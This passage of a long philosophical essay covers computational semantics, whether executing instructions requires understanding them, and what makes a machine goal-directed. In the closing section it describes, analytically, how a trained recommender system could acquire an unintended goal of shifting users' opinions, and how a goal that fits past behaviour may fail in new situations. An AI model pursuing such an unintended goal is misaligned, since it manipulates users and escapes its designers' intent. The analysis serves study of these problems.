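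Rapaport concludes that all understanding of this kind is ultimately syntactic. The last step of the argument is probably the weakest, because the chain might end in something else, such as perception or a practical skill. Rapaport considers "intuitive understanding" but counts it as syntactic because it comes from familiarity with a domain. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but also weaker. If Keller's familiarity with water was already syntactic understanding, the conclusion does not show that understanding consists of manipulating symbols, at least in any ordinary sense of "symbol".

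Turner, like Rapaport, allows an explanation of meaning to end in a system of internal relations. He argues that the rules for evaluating programs can serve as axioms. This is his reply to some computer scientists who object that the rules only turn symbols into other symbols, so a language needs mathematical objects for its symbols to refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Turner's reply with a letter from the mathematician David Hilbert, who held that axioms define concepts purely by relating them to each other. Hilbert's axioms for points would hold equally well of "love, law, chimney-sweep" if these things stood in the right relations.

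### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the dispute is about the word "semantic". Rapaport applies it to whatever helps someone understand a thing, and Turner to whatever determines how the thing is correctly used. A piano version of a symphony may help a listener understand the symphony, but nobody would correct the composer's score to match it. The piano version is therefore a semantic interpretation in Rapaport's sense but not in Turner's. Rapaport had also accepted from the start that an implementation must satisfy the definitions in the specification, which is most of Turner's point about stacks and sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that one could answer Turner's objections by denying that semantics has to supply a standard of correctness.

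But the two accounts differ over bad implementations. Albert Goldfain asked Rapaport whether a performance that follows a score exactly except for one missed note implements the score with a side effect or misimplements it. Rapaport left the question for future work. On Turner's account, the performance is wrong if the musicians are playing from the score. If someone is instead writing the score from a recording of the performance, and includes a note that nobody played, the score is wrong.

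### Specification and theory

Turner develops this idea in *Computational Intention*, using a program for Euclid's method. In slightly simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
read x, y
r := x mod y
while r ≠ 0 do
    x := y
    y := r
    r := x mod y
write y
```

Here "x mod y" is the remainder from dividing x by y. Given 48 and 36, the program first sets r to 12. This is not zero, so x becomes 36, y becomes 12 and r becomes 0. The loop ends, and the program writes 12, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36.

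Now suppose that somebody has typed "write x" in the last line. The program goes through the same steps but writes 36, which does not divide 48. Turner's condition for the program to agree with the definition is that, for all x, y and z:

P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

P(x, y, z) means that the program writes z when given x and y. With the bug, P(48, 36, 36) is true and Gcd(48, 36, 36) is false, so the program and the definition do not match. The formula does not determine which of them to change.

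For a programmer who has taken the definition as a specification, the program is wrong, and the last line should go back to "write y". But Turner also imagines someone who finds the program on a piece of paper, doesn't know the language, and runs it on various numbers to form a theory of what it does. If they have the version with "write x", they might guess that it finds greatest common divisors, until it writes 36 for 48 and 36. They might then guess that it writes the smaller of its two inputs, but for 48 and 18 it writes 12. Eventually they may work out that it writes the last number that Euclid's method divides, since the method finishes with 48 and 18 by dividing 12 by 6. Each time a guess fails, they change their description of the program rather than the program itself.

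According to Turner, the logical relation between the definition and the program is the same in both cases, and the only difference is which one governs the other. Turner compares this to how one proposition can serve as an assertion, a question or a command.

A statement can also change from a theory into a specification. When developers interview people about unwanted calls, they form a theory of what those people want. They might begin with "block all call centres", then learn that some of them want to hear from their bank's call centre, and revise the theory. Once everyone agrees on a version, the developers adopt it as the specification for the app. From then on, if the app doesn't match the statement, they change the app. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says the statement has been "hardened into a rule".

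People can disagree about governance even within mathematics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church introduced the lambda calculus, a small formal language that computes by substitution. For example, applying "the function that takes x to x + 1" to 3 gives 3 + 1. Some theorists think the rules of substitution define the calculus, so any mathematical model of it must respect them. In Turner's view, Dana Scott, who invented an important family of such models, seems to have given the models authority over the rules, so that if the rules had no model, the rules would have to change.

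Turner extends the account to physical machines. An abstract machine may represent a physical one, as a physicist's equations represent a billiard ball, or it may be the specification for building one. With p for an operation of the abstract machine and o for the matching physical operation, the two conditions are:

- Representation: F(p(a, b)) = o(F(a), F(b)), where F maps abstract states to physical ones.
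- Specification: G(o(a, b)) = p(G(a), G(b)), where G maps physical states to abstract ones.

For an adding machine, the condition on G means that reading the result off the machine gives the same number as reading off the two inputs and adding them. Turner also requires each mapping to reach every state on the other side, and calls the two cases mirror images. But the logical relation is not quite the same in both. Many slightly different voltages in a chip count as a 1, so voltages are easy to map to digits, but a mapping from the two digits can reach only two voltages, not all of them. Representing a machine can therefore differ from specifying one in more than somebody's attitude.

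Still, a mapping alone does not determine what a machine is for. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, it is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same circuit is an OR gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Turner's account requires someone to have adopted one of these descriptions as the standard.

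### Errors at several levels

Giuseppe Primiero, who devised the six levels from intention to execution, thinks both accounts are too simple. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he wrote with Turner and Nicola Angius, includes his objections. He argues that Rapaport's account leaves out incorrect implementations and that, even if it included them, it could trace an error to only one level, because it relates one syntactic level to one interpretation. Turner's account distinguishes correct from incorrect implementations, but it always describes an error as an artifact's failure to meet a specification. The cause may be at some other level, and the levels below may have inherited the error.

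Primiero instead treats implementation as a relation between any level and any level above it. A running machine implements its machine code, source code, algorithm and specification. This allows for several kinds of correctness, and the whole system is correct only if the implementation is correct at every level. For example, when the faulty version of Euclid's program writes 36, the machine may be executing the program correctly, even though the program does not follow the algorithm and its output does not meet the specification.

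Primiero's definition is also stricter than a check of the output alone when two errors cancel out. Suppose the source code mistakenly has "write x", and a faulty compiler turns this into an instruction to write y. The machine still prints the correct greatest common divisor, such as 12 for 48 and 36, but on Primiero's definition the system is incorrect at two levels. This matters in practice because repairing the compiler would make the program give wrong answers.

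Turner could reply that his relation applies to each pair of neighbouring levels, so comparing every pair would reveal both errors. *Design, Malfunction, Validity*, Primiero's review of Turner's book, quotes Turner as saying that each level can malfunction in its own way. Primiero's objection therefore seems weaker against Turner than against Rapaport, who had left the question of misimplementation open. It does show that "the machine meets its specification" may be too coarse to reveal what has gone wrong.

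Fresco and Primiero classify errors by kind as well as by level, and the call-filtering app could illustrate all three kinds. If its requirements contradict each other, the error is conceptual. If its search method skips the last number on the blacklist, the error is material, because the program does not do what its specification requires. If the phone's memory chip fails, the error is "performable", their term for a hardware breakdown.

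Malware is harder to classify. In the review, Primiero points out that when an attacker alters a system's design, the system may comply perfectly with the altered design, so technically it is not malfunctioning. On Turner's account, one can say that the owner never gave the altered design any authority and the system is still malfunctioning by the owner's standard. That seems right, but it means that a person who trusts a machine because it meets its specification also needs to know whose specification it is.

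### Taking a statement as the standard

Turner's account requires an agent to take a statement as the standard. If taking it that way were just a private mental state, Kripke's puzzle about "plus" would return, since nothing in a person's past thoughts seems to settle which function they meant. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead cites the philosopher David Pears's suggestion that anyone who acts intentionally must know what they are doing and when they have succeeded. People show that they have taken a definition as a specification by using it as one. They check the 36 against the definition of the greatest common divisor, reject the program and, if someone asks why, point to the definition.

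A machine running Euclid's program does none of this. It conforms to the definition, but it would run the version with "write x" in the same way. Similarly, the Taum Sauk controller could not treat the indicated level as a theory about the water, as the staff did when they corrected its reading.

Software that checks other software is a less clear case. Suppose an automatic checker runs the faulty program, finds that 36 does not divide 48, and refuses to install it. The checker keeps the definition fixed and rejects the program, as would a person who had taken the definition as a specification. But it does so because its programmers gave it its own specification, which is to reject any program whose output fails the definition. If conforming to a specification is not the same as adopting one, the checker has not adopted one either, and adding a second checker to supervise it would not help.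 On Pears's criterion, the checker would have to know what it was doing. Turner's account of governance does not explain what such knowledge would be in a machine, so it can't by itself show that no machine could have it.

The account also does not imply that a machine must adopt the standard itself before anyone may trust it. Somebody has to adopt the standard, but this can be the people who make and use the machine, as with a pocket calculator. They can also check an answer by hand if it looks wrong.

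## Whether carrying out instructions requires understanding them

Before electronic computers, a computer was a person who worked through long calculations by hand, following rules that somebody else had drawn up. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing asked what such a person can do in principle, and his answer became the standard account of what a machine can compute. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the person's understanding this account left out.

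### Turing's human computer

Turing pictured somebody writing symbols in the squares of a child's arithmetic book. He replaced the book with a single long strip of paper, because computing doesn't depend on having two dimensions. He allowed only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. The person sees only a few squares at a time and has a finite number of "states of mind". The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, which is to change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and perhaps to enter a new state of mind.

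Turing also showed how to describe computation without referring to states of mind. Suppose the computer, a person working by hand, does one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets everything. Before leaving, they write a note explaining how to continue. When they return, they follow the note to carry out one more step, then write the next note.

A machine that does the same work needs only a table. This one starts at the left-hand end of two groups of strokes, with one blank square between them:

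| State | If the square has a stroke | If the square is blank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Move right, stay in A | Write a stroke, move right, go to B |
| B | Move right, stay in B | Move left, go to C |
| C | Erase it and stop | (Never happens) |

Given three strokes, a blank and two strokes, the machine fills in the blank, making six strokes in a row. It then erases the stroke at the far end, leaving five. It has added 3 and 2 if we read n strokes as the number n. The machine's table contains no reference to numbers or addition. Somebody has to correlate the symbols with numbers first, as with the machine that doubled strokes. Rescorla (2007) makes this point about Turing's machines in general in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*.

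Daniel Dennett thinks Turing's insight was that computing doesn't require understanding. Human computers had to understand mathematics to do their jobs, but Dennett writes that one could take their tasks and "squeeze out the last tiny smidgens of understanding", a line Rapaport quotes with approval.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote programs in English for human computers who worked on German codes during the Second World War, and they did not need to know what the programs were doing. In 1948 he described a chess program that a person could carry out with pencil and paper without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the symbols were chess moves. So people could do this work without understanding its purpose, though they still had to understand English.

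Logicians call a method "mechanical" if, among other things, it requires no insight or ingenuity from the person who carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that this is a technical use of the word, different from its everyday meaning. A person following such a method may still need to know what "move right" means, but if Dennett is right, a machine can carry out the instruction without knowing this.

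### Turner's dilemma

Turner's book raises a problem about this last bit of understanding. Suppose first that the most basic instructions, which Turner calls "atomic", have meanings:

1. Somebody who carries out a meaningful instruction must use its meaning, at least at first, or they would not know what to do.
2. They might learn to do it without thinking, but they would have to learn it by way of simpler instructions.
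3. No instructions are simpler than the atomic ones.
4. So a person must understand the atomic instructions in order to carry them out.

Now suppose that the atomic instructions have no meanings:

1. A program gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts.
2. A program for a Turing machine consists of atomic instructions, joined by conditions such as "if the square is blank".
3. So every such program is meaningless, which is absurd.

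Turner concludes that the instructions seem to have meanings yet need no thought, and finds it hard to see how both can be true.

Rapaport finds the two arguments confusing because he can't tell whether they are about people or machines. Turner starts from a remark that a program can require any number of mechanical manipulations but no judgements about what they mean. He credits it to Turing, but it comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who was writing about digital computers. Turner applies it to a human computer. The difference matters because the first argument is much more plausible for a person reading a rule book than for a machine.

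The argument's second step is doubtful even for people. Wittgenstein observed that a child who is beginning to talk learns words through training, not explanation. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, connects this point with Wittgenstein's interest in how people follow rules. A child can learn to write a stroke in an empty square by copying an adult and being corrected, without any simpler instructions. The child may then understand the instruction, but if so, the understanding came from the training and was not needed to begin it.

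### Adding without knowing it

Rapaport's own counterexample comes from 1992, when he was about to teach an introductory course that included spreadsheets, which he had never used. His teaching assistant gave him instructions along these lines:

1. Enter a number in cell 1.
2. Enter a number in cell 2.
3. In cell 3, type an equals sign, then click on cell 1 and click on cell 2.

Rapaport followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding two numbers. Some later versions of the software need a plus sign between the two clicks, which would have shown him what he was doing. When his assistant explained, he asked why she hadn't told him before they began.

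The instructions had a meaning that Rapaport did not know, but he still carried them out correctly. However, he admits that they were not atomic, and he knew what a number was and how to click on a cell. The story is therefore good evidence that a person can follow a procedure without knowing what it achieves, but weaker evidence against Turner, whose argument is about whether a person must understand each instruction.

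Rapaport deals with this by distinguishing the external meaning of the three steps, which is addition, from their internal meaning, which is typing and clicking in certain cells. He used only the internal meaning. He thinks a computer can have internal meaning too, since that requires only the ability to execute the instructions. This answers Turner only if something can use an internal meaning without understanding it, and Rapaport probably did understand the internal meaning he used at the spreadsheet.

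### Machines that do not follow instructions

Rapaport replies more directly that machines do not follow instructions at all. The table for the adding machine describes how that machine behaves. An engineer could build the machine out of gears, and it would behave as described without consulting the table, just as a stone falls without consulting the law of gravity. Rapaport's own comparison is with the brain. People don't follow orders from their brains, or understand what their brains make them do. They act as they do because of how their brains are wired.

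An ordinary laptop is a harder case, because it does seem to follow the program loaded into it. Turing showed that one machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if the other's table is written on its tape in code. Rapaport applies the same reply to the universal machine's own program, which is only a cycle of fetching the next coded instruction and executing it. The machine is simply built to go through that cycle. When it scans the code for "print 1", its wiring makes it print a 1 without first having to work out what the code means.

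This seems right, and it shows where the first half of Turner's dilemma goes wrong for machines. The engineer who connected the code for "print 1" to the printing mechanism had to understand what the instruction meant. Turner's premise that someone must use the meaning "to begin with" can therefore be true of the engineer without being true of the machine, which can carry out a meaningful instruction without understanding it.

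### Karel the Robot

The second half of the dilemma assumed that a program made of meaningless parts must be meaningless. Rapaport answers with Karel, a simulated robot that students use to learn programming. Karel has an instruction, "turnleft", that rotates it 90 degrees anticlockwise. It has no instruction for turning right, so a programmer defines one:

```
DEFINE-NEW-INSTRUCTION turnright AS
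BEGIN
  turnleft; turnleft; turnleft
END
```

Three left turns rotate Karel 270 degrees anticlockwise, which leaves it facing the same way as a quarter-turn clockwise would. From then on, "turnright" means "turn left three times" inside the program. Such meanings combine, so "turnright" twice in a row means six left turns, or 540 degrees, and Karel ends up facing backwards. This gives Turner a meaning for the whole that comes from the parts, without anyone having to connect the parts to anything outside the program. Rapaport calls this internal or syntactic semantics.

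Drew McDermott's warning about the names of subroutines applies to "turnright", because Karel would behave identically if the programmer had called the routine "turnleft3" or "banana". If the programmer had typed "turnleft" only twice, the internal meaning of "turnright" would be to turn around, and Karel would do that every time without any sign of trouble. This would be a mistake only to someone who knows what the English words mean or what the routine was for.

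The correct version can also cause trouble, because a real robot with a long arm would make this "right turn" by swinging the arm through three-quarters of a circle, and might hit somebody standing on its left. Turner can fairly object that internal meaning does not supply the standard of correctness he wants from a semantics. But his second argument required only some way for a program to have meaning, and Karel provides one.

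### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument about executing programs without understanding is the philosopher John Searle's, from 1980. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the instructions and hands back correct answers, so the people outside assume someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle argues that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program, no computer could do so just by running it.

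Searle usually disagrees with Rapaport, who thinks that a suitably programmed computer could understand a language, but they agree that execution doesn't require understanding. The man in Searle's Chinese room answers questions correctly without understanding them, as Rapaport says executors can. Someone who accepts Searle's claim that execution isn't sufficient for understanding can also accept Rapaport's claim that understanding isn't necessary for execution.

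The Chinese room thought experiment had a predecessor in a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

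But the students understood binary arithmetic, and the man in Searle's room reads English. Michael Philips objects in Philosophy Now that the man has to think to do his job, since he must understand instructions and recognise symbols. Philips considers this problem less serious than a second one, that computers do not literally "have syntax", just as a car that won't start is not literally trying to start. If Philips is right, the man is a poor model of a computer because he understands too much. Searle's story therefore can't show that execution needs no understanding at all, and Rapaport's gears and wiring are better evidence for that claim.

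### "Humans who calculate"

In 1947 Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." Lupacchini takes this puzzling remark as a compliment. Turing began by asking what processes a person can carry out when computing a number, and the logician Robin Gandy stressed that Turing's analysis makes no reference to calculating machines. Turing arrived at his machines by summarizing what human computers do.

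Shanker (2002), in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*, reads the remark as part of an attack. Wittgenstein had asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined that one came into existence by accident, and that an animal walked over its keys and made it produce the product of 25 and 20. He was reluctant to call this mathematics, because mathematical signs must also have a use outside mathematics. Shanker's example is somebody who owns 25 shares at $20 each, concludes that they have $500 invested, and can justify the figure if challenged by saying that 25 × 20 = 500.

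Wittgenstein also imagined people who find calculating machines in nature and cannot open them. They know nothing about calculation, but they use the machines to make predictions, much as others use calculation. For them, pressing the keys is an experiment. They might be disappointed by a surprising answer, but they would have no reason to call it a miscalculation.

On this view, following a rule involves being able to appeal to it when explaining, justifying or correcting what one does. *What Does "Computing" Mean?*, an online essay, describes what Shanker concluded from this in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987). Turing and his successors broke intelligent procedures down into tiny rules that a machine could follow without grasping their meaning. But if a rule is something people use to justify and correct what they do, a "meaningless subrule" is just a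 description of what causes what, not a rule that anything could follow. Turner cites Shanker's paper in his 2020 response to Rapaport and four other reviewers, and its argument would suit the first half of Turner's dilemma, where he asks how anyone could carry out an instruction without using its meaning.

Yet Rapaport agrees that a simple machine does not follow instructions and that its table is a description. He concludes that machines compute without understanding, while Wittgenstein, as Shanker reads him, concludes that they do not really calculate. On either view, someone who only wants the price of 25 shares can use the machine. But if Wittgenstein is right, they cannot rely on it to determine what counts as a mistake.

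### Meaning supplied from outside

Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, gives meaning a larger part in computing than Rapaport does. He argues that a calculator is a computer and a car is not because people take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers and operations, and understand its workings in those terms. He concludes that words such as "program" and "compiler" can never be defined in purely mechanical terms.

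Smith distinguishes an expression's declarative import, which is what it is about, from its procedural consequence, which is what happens when a machine processes it. In the programming language LISP, for example, an expression might set the variable A to 2 and add 1 to that value. Its declarative import is the number three. Its procedural consequence is that the machine returns the numeral "3" and A now has the value "2". Smith argues that a full account of the language has to include both.

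None of this requires the machine to know what an expression is about. Smith accepts that one can generally explain a computer's behaviour without mentioning the outside world, and he says that people attribute the meanings. His observation about finance programs also helps Rapaport: the data may stand for people and money, but the program's own terms stand for the data. The controller at Taum Sauk had the same two layers. Its instructions referred to a stored number, and only that number was supposed to refer to the water.

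Bozşahin (2018) raises an objection from the other direction in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*. He argues that a computer cannot consist only of symbols and relations between symbols, because then no computation could ever proceed. It must have primitive operations that it simply performs. For a Turing machine, these are moving left, moving right, reading, writing and changing state. A compiler may translate a program several times before it reaches the hardware, but when the compiled program runs, the computer only executes it.

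Rapaport replies in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* that the primitives are just the parts of the system that we can understand only through their relations to the rest. He adds that what counts as a symbol and what counts as its content can be reversed. Growing up in New York City, he knew the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits long before he saw a real one, so for him the word and the pictures were the content.

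It is reasonable to describe understanding as a relation between symbols, but Bozşahin's point was about execution. When a machine prints a 1, it does more than relate symbols to each other. Rapaport relied on this when he said that the universal machine is wired to print a 1 and does not have to interpret the code. Bozşahin's primitives also answer Turner's dilemma better than any theory of meaning, because they let the explanation of how a machine carries out an instruction end with something the machine does, without requiring it to grasp anything.

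### The restaurant paperwork

All these cases involve procedures that leave the executor nothing to decide. Rapaport's second story is about instructions that left some decisions to him. His wife had opened a restaurant and asked him to take over the morning paperwork and banking, based on the previous day's business. She wrote detailed instructions, and he tried to follow them while she watched, but they had gaps. She knew what to do, how to do it and why, and he found that he needed to know the reasons for the tasks to work out how to do them.

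This disturbed him, because he believed algorithms have the form "Do A" and not "To G, do A". He decided his wife had given him only a sketch of an algorithm. If she had filled in every detail, as she would have to for a computer program, he would not have needed to ask about the purpose. A machine "cannot ask why, so its algorithm has to be completely detailed."

One can turn the two stories into a general argument:

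1. At each step, something has to determine what the executor does next.
2. In a complete procedure, the instructions and the present situation always determine it, so the executor does not need to know the purpose.
3. In an incomplete procedure, the instructions sometimes leave several options open, or none.
4. Knowing the purpose can settle the matter, because the executor can choose whatever serves it.
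5. So a complete procedure requires no grasp of its purpose, and an incomplete one does.

The first half of the conclusion is sound, but the second half is too strong, because knowing the purpose is not the only way to fill a gap in the instructions. Suppose Rapaport was told to put the takings in the bank, but not that some coins should stay behind as change. He could have worked this out from the purpose of the paperwork, but he could also have asked his wife, or copied what she did the day before. A programmer could write a default rule to keep $100 in coins unless someone says otherwise. Knowing the purpose may not be enough, either, since someone who knows exactly why the money has to go to the bank may still not know which branch has the account.

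Whether a procedure is complete also depends on who carries it out. "Turn right" is complete for most adults, but it wasn't for Karel until somebody defined it. The spreadsheet instructions were complete for Rapaport but would not have been for someone who had never used a mouse. His claim that one could in principle fill every gap is more plausible for work like sums, where the possible situations are known in advance, than for a trip to the bank, where the teller might ask anything. Rapaport says that people would almost certainly call a robot "intelligent" if it could do the whole job, including talking to the teller.

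### A complete procedure that is wrong

A more serious limit of the argument is that a complete procedure can still be wrong for the situation. Suppose Rapaport's wife had filled every gap, and one instruction was to copy the total from the till receipt onto the deposit slip. One morning the till misprints $1,240 as $12,400. Somebody who merely follows the instructions will write $12,400 on the slip, but somebody who knows what a deposit slip is for will probably notice that the bag holds much less cash than that.

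The blocks robot that dropped its block and carried on had complete instructions, and so did the controller at Taum Sauk. The controller's program determined whether to keep pumping for every reading it might receive, so it could carry out its instructions without understanding dams. Complete instructions guarantee only that there is always a next step.

A defender of "Do A" can reply that the remedy is to specify A better. Counting the cash and comparing it with the receipt does not require understanding banking. At Taum Sauk, a programmer could have added a rule to stop pumping if both pumps were running and the reading had not changed for ten minutes. The controller could have followed this rule by comparing numbers, without understanding what water is. The rule would have stopped the pumps on the evening before the breach, when the reading did not change for about twelve minutes.

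But checks like these work only for the failures that designers foresee, and an executor that knew the purpose of its instructions might catch some of the others. The gap-filling argument doesn't cover this use of understanding, which is recognizing that the next step is a mistake even when the instructions are clear.

Acting on that discovery means departing from the instructions. Rapaport notes that a person who uses her understanding is no longer *merely* executing them, and so is no longer behaving as a computer. Turing was stricter, writing in 1950 that the human computer must follow fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail" (quoted in Lupacchini). The rule makes sense for arithmetic, since a clerk who improvises will usually make things worse. Under the same rule, a controller that understood why the reading at Taum Sauk had stopped rising would have had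 to keep pumping unless somebody had given it the authority to stop.

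## What it takes for a machine to have a goal

A machine's goal is whatever its own behaviour is directed at, which can differ from its purpose. Suppose a family buys a thermostat to keep the living room comfortable and sets it to 20 degrees. The thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature at its sensor falls below that setting. If somebody stands a lamp underneath it, the sensor stays at 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat's purpose is still a comfortable room, but its behaviour is directed at a reading of 20 degrees, so it achieves its goal even though the room is cold.

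Kripke argued that nobody can work out what a machine's makers meant it to do by examining the machine alone. Its goals ought to be easier to find, because they should show up in what it does. But a marble dropped into a bowl always ends up at the bottom, and it would be odd to say the marble has a goal. We therefore need either a test that a thermostat passes and a marble fails, or a reason to think that neither has a goal.

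### Behaviour that corrects itself

Self-regulating machines are old. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 description of Cornelis Drebbel's furnaces, one of which could hold a fire at any chosen heat. The modern argument about whether such machines have goals began when Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that not every machine has one. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's hands are not working towards any final state. A gun serves a purpose when somebody aims it, but they could also fire it at random. A homing torpedo is different, because seeking its target is part of how it works.

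Negative feedback distinguishes a machine that has a goal from one that doesn't. In negative feedback, the machine's distance from its goal controls what it does next. Suppose a torpedo is 10 degrees off course and at each step turns back by half its error. It will then be 5 degrees off, then 2.5, and so on. If it turned back by two and a half times its error, it would be 15 degrees off on the other side, then 22.5 degrees off on the first side, and it would miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to that of patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. On this account, the torpedo and the patient both still have a goal, because their errors drive the swings.

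The account is less clear about movements that are not corrected as they happen. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust on the way, and an engineer could set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine could not detect light. Rosenblueth and colleagues use both as examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The snake saw the frog before it struck, but the machine never received a signal from the lamp, so its goal seems to be the goal of whoever aimed it, as with the gun.

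The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the whole scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without bringing in human purposes. His most awkward example for them was a compass needle, which swings back towards north whenever something disturbs it. According to von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the needle's behaviour was passive, but conceded that it seemed desirable to call it purposeful.

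In that answer, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also described a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. The man would be in the same danger either way, although the difference would matter to a court.

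If compass needles have goals, so do a great many other things. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. The marble returns to the bottom of the bowl from any direction and after any nudge, much as the body keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. When there is too much water in the blood the kidneys remove more of it, and when there is too little the muscles release more. The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a condition that would let in the blood and keep out the marble. Bedau considers several versions, and most of them let in some modified pendulum:

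- If the system must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length varies with the temperature and its weight does not.
- If it must have two independent restoring forces, somebody can put a magnet under a steel pendulum.
- If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other.

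Bedau blames the attempt to define goals without reference to value. Von Glasersfeld, following William Powers, gives a more mechanical answer. A feedback device compares what it senses with a reference value inside it, such as the setting on a dial. A compass needle, a marble and a pendulum, with or without a magnet, have no such setting. This also explains the lamp, since a thermostat controls its own reading. But the answer may exclude too much. A Watt governor holds an engine at a steady speed using spinning arms that close a steam valve as the engine speeds up, yet it is hard to point to any part that compares that speed with a stored value.

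### Goals that help people predict

Dennett describes an "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. In Dennett's view, if this works reliably, the thing has those goals, whatever is inside it. Somebody playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win.

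*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) challenges a formal theory derived from Dennett's idea, which counts something as an agent if its behaviour has a shorter description in terms of an objective. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so that its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water. Dennett can reasonably reply that crediting the rock with a goal doesn't improve any prediction, because anyone who knows its size and weight can already tell that it will stay where it is.

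Bedau objects to any view that makes goals depend on an observer, because there are probably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though no human takes an interest in them. This objection does not quite refute Dennett, who can say that the intentional stance *would* work on those organisms if anybody tried it.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised a harder problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post by jbkjr. Even if a goal has predicted a system's behaviour well in every situation so far, that alone is no reason to expect it to do so in a new kind of situation, which is where people most need the prediction. For example, "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" predict the same behaviour from a thermostat until a lamp heats the sensor more than the room. Jbkjr replied that one can also demand predictions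 that hold in new settings, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works. Making those assumptions again involves looking at the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

### Acting differently if the effects were different

Kenton and colleagues propose a test of their own. Agents, they say, are systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

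0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and give it time to learn this. Choosing right now gives it a 0.3 chance and choosing left a 0.7 chance, because it will usually slip towards the cheese. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to choosing left. To check that the mouse is not just trying to be on the right, the experimenters can break the link between where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it was trying to be on the right only as a means of getting the cheese.

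The rock fails this test because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe. An ordinary thermostat fails too. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the trained program generally is not, because it no longer adapts.

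A homing torpedo may chase a ship with great skill, yet it would steer away if somebody crossed the wires to its rudder. A human pilot would notice the crossed wires and compensate, but a pilot who had no time to notice would also miss. Using this difference to decide whether a machine has a goal therefore depends largely on what counts as giving it a chance to discover the fault.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge other limits. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, their method wrongly counts the two as a single agent. And if the modeller leaves the real goal out of the model, the method picks out the causes of that goal instead. For example, a cleverer thermostat might try the switch both ways and keep whichever setting brings its reading closer to 20 degrees. It would pass the test, but somebody who left the sensor reading out of the model would conclude that the thermostat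 was aiming at the room's temperature.

The causal test is most useful when a system's makers might be wrong about its goal. Some researchers had worried that systems which recommend content would push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build the user model from data on past users. In that case, if people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would what the system learned to recommend. By the causal test, the system would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although nobody had given it that purpose. This conclusion comes from analysing a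 diagram, not from testing a working recommender, but it shows how a careful designer could miss a goal.

### Whose goal it is

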